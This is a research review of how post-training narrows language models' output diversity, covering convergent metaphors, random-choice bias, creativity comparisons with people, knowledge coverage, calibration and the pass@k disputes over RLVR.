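Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, propose that pretraining creates a model's favoured answers and post-training only reveals and amplifies them. They first compared stages of post-training in four models from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, using 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Answers to the same prompt were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only a little more so. Nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers after SFT as after the later stages. This comparison didn't include the base models, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it.

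The researchers therefore ran their own SFT on the Llama 3.1 8B base model, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format "[topic] is a [image]" but covered none of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model then wrote 100 metaphors per topic at T = 1. For every topic except hope, one image was clearly the most common, although the training data contained none of these top images.

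They then added one metaphor for each test topic and repeated the training. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new outputs if it was already the model's most common image, but in only 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not adopt implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. After training on the sandwich metaphor, it still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

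Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, though their follow-up weakens this conclusion. When they repeated an implausible metaphor for time in the training set, the model learned it from five to seven copies, less than 1% of the set. One odd example may not override a strong preference, but a modest number of similar ones can, and real SFT datasets may contain many similar answers to common requests.

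Base models' outputs can also converge without further training. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 produced varied images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with three well-known metaphors, or with "Sure! Happy to help.", the outputs converged. With the cheerful opening, 87% of Llama's metaphors for time used a river, while 85% of OLMo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. Convergence was weaker for other topics. For nostalgia, the most common image appeared in only 16% to 31% of metaphors, depending on the model.

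So a base model can be narrow in one context and broad in another. This fits its training, since clichés are probably common after other clichés, and an assistant's cheerful opening predicts an assistant's typical answer. Human writing may not be the only source of the favourites, because recent base models may already have learned from assistant-style text. Fortier and colleagues suggest this as a reason Qwen3 converged with less prompting. In that case, some of the "latent" convergence would be left over from the post-training of earlier models.

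The most common metaphors also change. With the cheerful opening, the base Llama model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine and language to a bridge. After SFT with the food metaphors, it most often compared nostalgia to a photograph and language to a map. Adding nature-themed metaphors to a base model's prompt shifted its images towards mist, seeds and fog. Many different metaphors seem able to become a base model's most common one, and the context or the SFT data helps determine which does.

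Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar pattern in random choices such as digits and dice rolls. They worded each of 15 tasks in 100 ways, from playful to formal, and sampled 2,000 valid answers per wording. In the base models, the wording strongly affected the distribution of answers. After SFT, all wordings produced similar distributions, close to one that the base model had already produced for some wording. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly concentrated probability on the peaks of that distribution, although this pattern did not hold for numbers from 1 to 500.

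This supports the idea that SFT selects one of the base model's existing distributions. But Samanta and colleagues picked the closest match to the SFT results from all 100 base distributions. With so many candidates and only a few possible outcomes, they might have found a fairly close match even if SFT had created the new distribution independently. West is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

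### Narrow training data

The Olmo 3 results suggest that the training data also matters. The steepest loss came from SFT on answers from only two models, and a second round on broader data recovered part of it. If SFT only exposed fixed preferences, broader examples should have made little difference.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained thousands of small models on samples from an artificial language, so they knew exactly how varied the outputs should be. Starting with a model concentrated on the language's most common outputs added to mode collapse at intermediate sample sizes. With the smallest samples, other sources of error caused the collapse. Neither the starting model nor the amount of data alone was enough to predict the result.

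*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Liu found SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, the opposite of the pattern in Olmo 3's Think version. Differences in training data and settings can explain this contrast, but a fixed tendency in base models can't easily explain it.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the narrowing of samples to instruction tuning, although the same models can still describe the distribution they should be sampling from. The models therefore retain some information about the alternatives, and the narrowing affects which answers they give by default more than which ones they can represent.

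The two accounts are compatible if they explain different things. The base model's preferences help explain why a river is the favourite. The SFT data help explain why that favourite dominates under almost any wording, and enough examples favouring something else can replace it. Preference tuning can then narrow the distribution further through small differences in reward or raters' liking for familiar text.

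The accounts conflict only over whether more varied SFT data would help. Fortier and colleagues doubt that it would, but they changed only a few metaphors at a time rather than varying the data broadly. The partial recovery in Olmo 3 is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the choice of data can preserve at least some of the variety.

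## What happens to creativity when entropy falls?

A creative output is both new and valuable. What counts as valuable depends on the task. A story has to be worth reading, for example, and a new use for a brick has to work. One output can be newer but less valuable than another. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) cites an experiment by Stevenson and colleagues (2022) in which people and GPT-3 suggested unusual uses for objects. People's ideas scored higher for originality and surprise, while GPT-3's scored higher for usefulness.

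Novelty also depends on what an output is compared with. A reader who sees one metaphor can judge whether it is fresh, but not whether the model gave the same one to the last hundred users. A model that always returned the same excellent metaphor would score highly on every output but have no variety. Post-training can push a model in this direction because the reward usually scores each answer on its own. For example, an AI judge rated Olmo 3's stories higher after post-training, but the stories were more alike.

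How much a narrow spread costs depends on how many outputs someone looks at. Suppose readers score poems from 0 to 10. A base model's poems average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and a post-trained model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves, the best poem in a batch has these average scores:

| Poems in the batch | Best poem, base model | Best poem, post-trained model |
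|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| 15 | 8.5 | 6.9 |

The post-trained model is better for generating a single poem, but the base model is better when someone will read at least three poems and keep the best one.

### Random numbers and games

In some tasks an output is good because it is unpredictable, so researchers can score it without relying on taste. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) uses several such tasks to compare the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each. Three came from the Tülu 3 project: one trained with SFT, one with DPO and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

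Each model first produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base models favoured 7 slightly, while the post-trained models favoured it heavily, with Llama-Instruct giving 7 most of the time. By a standard measure of unevenness, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from a uniform distribution as the base models.

The models then wrote sequences of ten random integers from 0 to 10. With 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions now used the numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did this by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences has no repeats, yet this was the most common result for every post-trained model. For the base models, the most common result was three repeats, as in truly random sequences. Someone who knows that a model never repeats a number can guess the tenth one correctly half the time, because only two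 numbers are left.

Two games measure how much this predictability hurts the model's play. In rock-paper-scissors, the model played against a program that could see the probabilities for its next move and chose the best reply. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the hiding place that the model was most likely to choose. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
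|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models were also predictable, but less so than the post-trained models. In rock-paper-scissors, their most likely move typically had a probability of about one half, compared with one third under random play. The post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

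This opponent is a worst case, since an ordinary player can't read a model's probabilities. West and Potts also suggest the loss may be good for safety, because people mostly use mixed strategies in competitive and sometimes deceptive settings.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts needed human judges to evaluate poetry. The 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, participants compared random pairs drawn from five poems per model. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately, with 60 pairs for each, and a statistical model turned their choices into a ranking.

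| Contests won (out of 4) | Base | Llama-Instruct | Tülu, full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasantness | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Preference | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The base model won all four originality contests, which would happen only one time in 81 if each model were equally likely to write the winning poem. That is fairly good evidence for such a small experiment, but it is about the best poem in a batch rather than a typical one. In the preference contests, the base model's poems had a median rank of 10.5 out of 15.

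Preference correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training a model on judgements like these would reward pleasant writing but not originality. Consistent with this, all five poems about sleep from one post-trained model begin with "Softly", and four begin with "Softly darkness". By contrast, the base model's most original coffee poem is about how caffeine affects receptors in the brain.

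### Do different models have the same ideas?

If each model tended to repeat different answers, users could get some variety back by switching between models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They used GPT-4o to search 37,426 queries that people had sent to GPT-4 for those with many possible good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 queries. More than 70 models answered 100 of these queries, and the paper gives detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model wrote 50 answers per query at T = 1 and top-p = 0.9.

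The researchers measured the embedding similarity between answers, where 1 means identical. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, so switching models added little variety. DeepSeek-V3 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models reached 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

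The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the 1,250 answers from the 25 models, one large group compared time to a river and a smaller one compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), two of whom also wrote the critique of min-p, dispute much of this. They had a language model label the image in each metaphor across 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5%. Among the 617 of these that used a single metaphor, the effective number of images was 1.86.

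So describing the answers as two clusters is wrong, but they are at least as concentrated as that description implies. The choice of topic matters more. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics fixed in advance, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

Their other main objection is that a similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks. Answers to two unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. For pairs with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The comparable figure in *Artificial Hivemind* is 61.2%, from a test with min-p sampling. This is two to three times the rate for different ideas, so there is still a real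 excess of similarity. The ratio is rough because Jiang and colleagues describe their figures sometimes as shares of pairs and sometimes as averages per prompt.

*Artificial Hivemind* also includes no human answers. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

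Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity within a model of 0.805, in line with the earlier result.

### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett's 2025 preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same*, reports answers from 102 people as well as 22 models on three standard tests. One asks for creative uses of a book, a fork and other objects. Another asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each the next that comes to mind. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

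Originality is the distance in meaning between an answer and its prompt or, in the third test, between the ten words. Variability is the distance between the answers of different people or different models. The variability comparison used one model from each of seven developers, so that models from the same family wouldn't make the answers look too similar.

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Variability, models | Variability, people |
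|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Word chain | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as people, but their answers were much more alike than people's were. Part of the gap in the first test came from the models' similar phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers, the gap shrank but remained large, at 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people.

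The participants might have used language models themselves, so the researchers also compared their results with answers people had given in person, mostly before such models were common. The variability was broadly similar.

Because all seven models are assistants, the study can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training and how much from pretraining on similar text. It also measures only novelty, since the distance between words doesn't show whether an idea would work.

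Other comparisons of individual creativity disagree about whether models or people do better. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, find that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons but not the best performers. Biskjaer and de Rooij, in *Generative AI has not (yet?) surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, pooled 17 experiments and found a small advantage for AI that was not statistically significant. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a study of 9,198 people, who did slightly better than models on the test of unrelated words. The paper calls the combination of individually creative answers and low overall diversity an "AI creativity paradox".

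### When people write with AI

People who work with a model can reject or rewrite its suggestions, which should reduce the effect. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who had help from a GPT model produced stories that were more creative, but also more alike, than those of writers without it.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 such results from 19 studies. AI use made creative work slightly but significantly more uniform. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the difference as 0.334 standard deviations and reports that publication bias doesn't explain it. If the scores follow bell curves, work done with AI would be the less varied of the two in about 59% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The gap between models and people on Wenger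 and Kenett's test of creative uses was 2.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to 94%. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast suggests that people keep much of their own variety when they work with a model.

A small effect can still add up if millions of people use the same few models, as the conference paper argues. Grant applications may already show this. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on an analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards from two US funding agencies between 2021 and 2025. The analysis linked language model use to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects. Researchers who use these tools may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments.

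### Does a higher temperature restore creativity?

In 2024, Peeperkorn and colleagues had one model write stories at different temperatures to test the common claim that temperature is the creativity setting. Higher temperatures made the stories only slightly more novel, and also less coherent.

West and Potts ran a more direct test, in which models picked random numbers from 0 to 10. They raised the temperature of each post-trained 8-billion-parameter model, in steps up to T = 3, until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. Even then, the post-trained models' numbers were less uniform than the base model's. Much of the added entropy came from tokens that were not valid answers, rather than from a more even spread across the valid numbers.

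Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2 and used min-p to keep the text coherent. The share of cases with a similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61.2%, but most answers remained very similar. Because this test changed two settings at once, it can't isolate the effect of temperature. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. For the newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers only at a temperature of 1.

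Changing the prompt also has a limited effect. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as novel and bold as possible and promised them $200 for the highest score. Variability on the test of creative uses rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Telling the models to be bland and generic also raised it, to 0.492. Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 newer models to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

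### Counting only the good outputs

Most of these measures give a base model credit for variety even when its outputs are useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count only outputs that are good enough. They call the result effective semantic diversity, and in its simplest form it is

number of distinct valid outputs / number of outputs sampled

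Open-ended programming tasks make it possible to apply this without human judges. Each of 108 prompts describes the input to a function, such as rows of four numbers, but not what the function should do. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results on every test input.

Suppose a base model writes ten programs, of which three run, and all three do different things. Its effective diversity is 3/10, or 0.3. If a post-trained model also writes ten programs, and nine run but do only five different things between them, its effective diversity is 5/10, or 0.5. But among only the programs that run, the base model is more varied, with three distinct programs out of three compared with five out of nine.

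Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Preference-tuned models often looked less diverse without a quality requirement, but with one they were more diverse than base or SFT models because they produced so many more valid outputs. Their valid programs were still less varied than those of the other models. This agrees with the Olmo 3 results, where correct answers became more common but more alike. Intermediate temperatures worked best, because the models repeated the same programs at low temperatures and wrote broken ones at high temperatures.

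However, part of a model's score on their main measure for programs can come from its failures. The measure compares all pairs of outputs and, as written, counts a pair as different whenever one program works and the other fails. Five identical working programs and five broken ones therefore score 0.56, the same as ten working programs split evenly between two kinds.

For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. There is no cut-off here. The score for a pair of stories is

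quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Because the formula multiplies two quality scores, quality strongly affects the result. Two stories from a post-trained model with a quality of 0.8 each and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.19. Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 each and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.13. If the judge rated the base model's stories at 0.5 instead, they would score 0.20, slightly higher than the post-trained model's. The comparison can therefore depend on how harshly an AI judge marks unpolished writing, and Schaeffer and colleagues point to evidence that such judges prefer text like their own.

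The number of samples matters too. Suppose 20% of a base model's outputs are good, spread evenly over 50 ideas, and 90% of a post-trained model's are good, spread evenly over five.

| Outputs sampled | Distinct good ideas, base model | Distinct good ideas, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 5.0 |

The post-trained model is ahead for the first 26 samples, and the base model is ahead after that. The result of Shypula and colleagues is the relevant one for someone who wants a handful of usable ideas. Someone who can generate hundreds of samples and has a way to discard the bad ones may do better with the base model.

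The result can also depend on how "good" is defined. In West and Potts's poetry contests, a threshold based on preference would remove most of the base model's poems, including some that readers found original. Automatic scores are an unreliable basis for such a threshold. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts, then compared the average ratings with those of reward models and AI judges. Agreement was weaker when the answers were similar in quality and when the human raters disagreed, both of which are common in creative work.

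## What happens to knowledge coverage?

A model's answers can become less varied while the facts behind them stay in its weights, so this section distinguishes stored knowledge, knowledge coverage and calibration. Stored knowledge is information in the weights that some prompt, measurement or further training could bring out. Knowledge coverage is the range of valid answers that repeated sampling produces. Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. For example, when a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, 70% of them are correct.

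### How one change affects all three

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given many questions, each with three possible answers, and always assigns those answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its top answer is then right on 60% of the questions, its second on 30% and its third on 10%. If some change squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, as a temperature of 0.5 would, they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

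| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top answer | 60% | 78% |
| How often the top answer is right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a single sampled answer is right | 46% | 53% |
| Chance that at least one of ten samples is right | 96% | 89% |
| Chance that the third answer appears in ten samples | 65% | 20% |

The stored knowledge is intact, because anyone who knows that the probabilities were squared can recover the originals by taking square roots. A user who asks once is better off, but someone who can check ten answers is less likely to find a correct one among them. The model is also now overconfident by 18 percentage points.

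Rewarding a model for correct answers favours this kind of change. If the model always gave its top answer, its accuracy would rise to 60%, the best possible with this information, but it would cover only one answer per question.

Real post-training can change how a model ranks its answers, and it can make an answer so unlikely that no practical number of samples would find it. Because it doesn't apply a reversible formula, experiments are needed to tell whether the information survives.

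### Is the information still in the weights?

Instruction-tuned models retain some knowledge that their samples don't show, since they can still describe distributions that they fail to sample from. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found signs of a deeper loss. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF, using nine collections of text that included web pages, scientific papers, news stories and conversations with assistants. They measured perplexity, the effective number of tokens a model is choosing between as it predicts someone else's text. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine collections, even the assistant conversations.

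To test whether RLHF had only covered up the base model's predictions, Li and colleagues trained both the base and RLHF models a little further on each collection of ordinary text. The RLHF models still predicted the text less well. This shows that the lost ability is hard to recover, though longer training might have closed the gap. The RLHF models may not have lost any facts, because predicting a news story takes a sense of its style as well as knowledge of its subject, and RLHF may have damaged only the sense of style.

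The same study shows that coverage can shrink even when the wording varies. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its RLHF version. They chose the top-p settings so that both models used a similar variety of short word sequences. Even so, the RLHF model's most common 10-gram (ten consecutive words or tokens) appeared in an average of 60% of its answers to a prompt. Its answers tended to repeat the same phrases in the same order, with variation in the text between them.

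Li and colleagues suggest that these phrases work as an outline. Predicting its own later text helps a model write a long, coherent answer, whereas a model of the web has to assign probability to many continuations wherever human writers differ. On this view, a model's output has to narrow somewhat for it to act towards a goal.

### Counting the claims in a model's answers

Coverage of facts is hard to measure because most subjects have no complete list of facts. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the different claims in a model's answers and calls the result epistemic diversity. The study tested 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics. Thirty were general, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries.

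For each topic, every system answered 200 differently worded requests, such as one for an essay. Llama 3.1 70B then split the answers into single claims, three sentences at a time. A smaller model clustered the claims by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The score is the effective number of clusters.

Comparing equal numbers of claims would be unfair, because a thousand claims may cover everything a repetitive model can produce but only a small part of what a varied model can. The researchers used the number of claims that occurred only once to estimate how complete each sample was. For example, if 200 of 1,000 claims are the only ones in their clusters, the next claim has about a 20% chance of being new, so the sample is about 80% complete. They then cut the samples down to the same level of completeness before comparing them.

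As a baseline, they applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. The average scores per topic were:

| Source | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Google results | 3,110 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse system | 2,621 |
| Average system, with search results in its prompt | about 1,600 |
| Average system, on its own | about 940 |

(The last two figures are estimates from a regression across the systems.)

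Google's score in the study is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's, which makes GPT-5's score 15.7% lower than Google's. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses this comparison by putting GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google. The true gap is probably larger, because the Google sample was less complete than the others and the researchers could not correct for this. For the average system without search results, the gap is about 70%.

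More encouragingly, diversity rose from one generation to the next in every family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the finding that newer models repeat themselves as much as older ones, but that finding is based on embedding similarity, which is poor at telling claims apart. For example, a sentence calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another denying it had a similarity of 0.94. When Wright and colleagues applied an embedding measure to their own data, most of the improvement disappeared.

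All 27 systems were post-trained, so the rise doesn't show that post-training now preserves more of the base model's range. It could also come from better pretraining or from longer, more detailed answers.

The researchers did not check whether the claims were true, either. This matters for one of their more surprising results, that small models produced more diverse claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so concentrate on fewer continuations. But small models also tend to make more factual errors, and every new error counts as a new claim. New errors on web pages also count as new claims in the Google baseline.

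The study also examined whose knowledge the models express. For topics from eight countries, the researchers matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims covered the English articles significantly better for five countries and the local-language articles significantly better for none. All the prompts were in English, so prompts in the local language might have brought out more local knowledge. Adding search results to the prompt helped most for countries whose search results were diverse. The researchers searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained the most.

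### Ten answers to the same question

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares a base model with its post-trained version. Both versions of Qwen3-14B answered 200 questions ten times each at T = 1. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of misconceptions. The base model's ten answers to each question formed 9.26 clusters on average, compared with 3.58 for the post-trained model. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained model.

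Liu put answers in the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters, whatever their meaning, so two wordings of the same fact can count as different answers. The number of clusters also depends heavily on answer length. In a test on 50 questions, the post-trained model's answers formed 3.02 clusters with a limit of 40 tokens and 8.30 with a limit of 200. Longer answers leave more room for different wording, and probably for different details too.

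Not every model family shows a clear drop, either. In the Tülu 3 family, the average went from 9.46 clusters for the base model to 9.31 after all post-training, a difference that could be due to chance.

The base model's extra clusters could contain knowledge or errors. Liu describes the model's answers as factually meaningful, but only from reading some of them. If a question has one correct answer and ten samples give ten answers that differ in meaning, at least nine are wrong. An average of 9.26 clusters must therefore include many rewordings, many errors or both. In Olmo 3's mathematics answers, too, much of the variety that post-training removed consisted of mistakes.

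Variety in a model's answers can still be useful. When asked what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride, a post-trained model sometimes answered "The British are coming!", the popular misquotation, and sometimes "The Regulars are coming out", which is closer to the historical record. A model that always gave its most probable answer might never produce the more accurate one.

### When resampling no longer reveals doubt

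Semantic entropy and similar methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement between repeated answers, so they detect none when all the answers agree, even if the answer is wrong. Liu sampled ten answers to each of all 790 TruthfulQA questions and found that all ten agreed for 40% of the questions.

For those questions, disagreement between samples predicted errors no better than chance, with a score of 0.5. The model's per-token entropy scored 0.603, so its probabilities still contained some weak information about uncertainty that was missing from the finished answers. Across all 790 questions, per-token entropy scored 0.599 and entropy over clusters scored 0.548. Grouping the answers by meaning didn't help, with scores of about 0.51 on a subset of 200 questions.

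Liu did not test whether resampling would have revealed the base model's errors, and the cluster counts give a reason for doubt. When nearly every question produces nine or ten clusters, the count is almost as uninformative as when every question produces one. Resampling works best when a model's answers agree on what it has learned well and disagree on the rest.

TruthfulQA is also an especially hard test for this method because a base model trained on text full of a popular misconception may repeat it consistently, and resampling can't detect a consistent mistake. On a different post-trained model with longer answers, entropy over meanings scored 0.639. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, but they used other models and tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to post-training.

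### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. As in the example with three answers, sharpening can cause this without any loss of information, because it raises the model's confidence in its top answer but not that answer's accuracy.

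Later results are consistent with overconfidence in post-trained models. Liu prompted a model to classify its own TruthfulQA answers as true or false. It classified 89.7% as true, although another model labeled only 41.9% correct. In a separate check, the second model's labels agreed with the benchmark's reference answers only 77% of the time. The test didn't include a base model, so it doesn't show how much of the overconfidence came from post-training.

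Developers can often repair calibration afterwards. If answers with a stated confidence of 78% are right 60% of the time, developers can relabel 78% as 60%. When Liu applied this kind of correction to confidence scores based on per-token entropy, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18 percentage points to 2. But relabelling doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. It also doesn't restore coverage, because an answer that sampling never produces has no confidence score to correct.

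### Do base models solve more problems?

Mathematics and programming allow a sharper test of coverage, because a program can check each answer. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR, with k as high as 1,024. For mathematics, they started from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt without worked examples and sampled at T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95.

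The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, k, grew to the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern, but most of the starting models in those tests had already received some post-training.

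A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model has a 50% chance of solving each problem per attempt on half the problems, and a 2% chance on the other half. Suppose RLVR then raises the 50% to 90% and lowers the 2% to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 45% |
| 3 | 47% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

(The figures are the average share of problems solved.)

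Yue and colleagues saw a similar shift during training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Almost every problem that an RLVR model could solve, its base model could solve too. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding some solutions it could already produce but causes it to lose others.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When the researchers raised the RLVR model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

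### How training can lose rare solutions

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes an explanation based on how few answers RLVR samples for each problem. GRPO, a common RLVR method, samples a group of answers and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight answers per group, the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)⁸, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem in one attempt.

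| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 98% |

Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the parameters that all problems share, which can make a rare solution even rarer before any group includes it. The damage should therefore be greatest on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. The model solves easier problems often enough to learn from them, and it has little coverage to lose on harder ones.

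Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on olympiad problems with three random seeds and reports losses concentrated in that range. One model family is limited evidence for a general explanation, but the explanation also fits the mathematics of the KL-regularised optimum, where every correct answer is more likely than it was in the reference model. The loss must therefore come from the way training proceeds, which also explains why raising the temperature afterwards recovers so little.

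### Lucky guesses

Large values of k also reward guessing. Both sides of this dispute use AIME, an American mathematics competition, as a benchmark, and its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. A base model's lead at large k could therefore come partly from varied guesses rather than varied solutions.

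To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6. Guessing doesn't seem to have favoured the base model, though the AIME sample is tiny. The programming results are stronger evidence against guessing, because a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

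*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. In their main comparison, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained with RLVR scored higher than the original model at every k up to 1,024.

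This result depends on the judge, which had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning. A base model may skip steps or present a sound solution badly, so some of the RLVR model's lead could reflect clearer writing. The result also comes from only one pair of models. But it shows that ordinary pass@k can overstate a base model's coverage on problems with short numerical answers.

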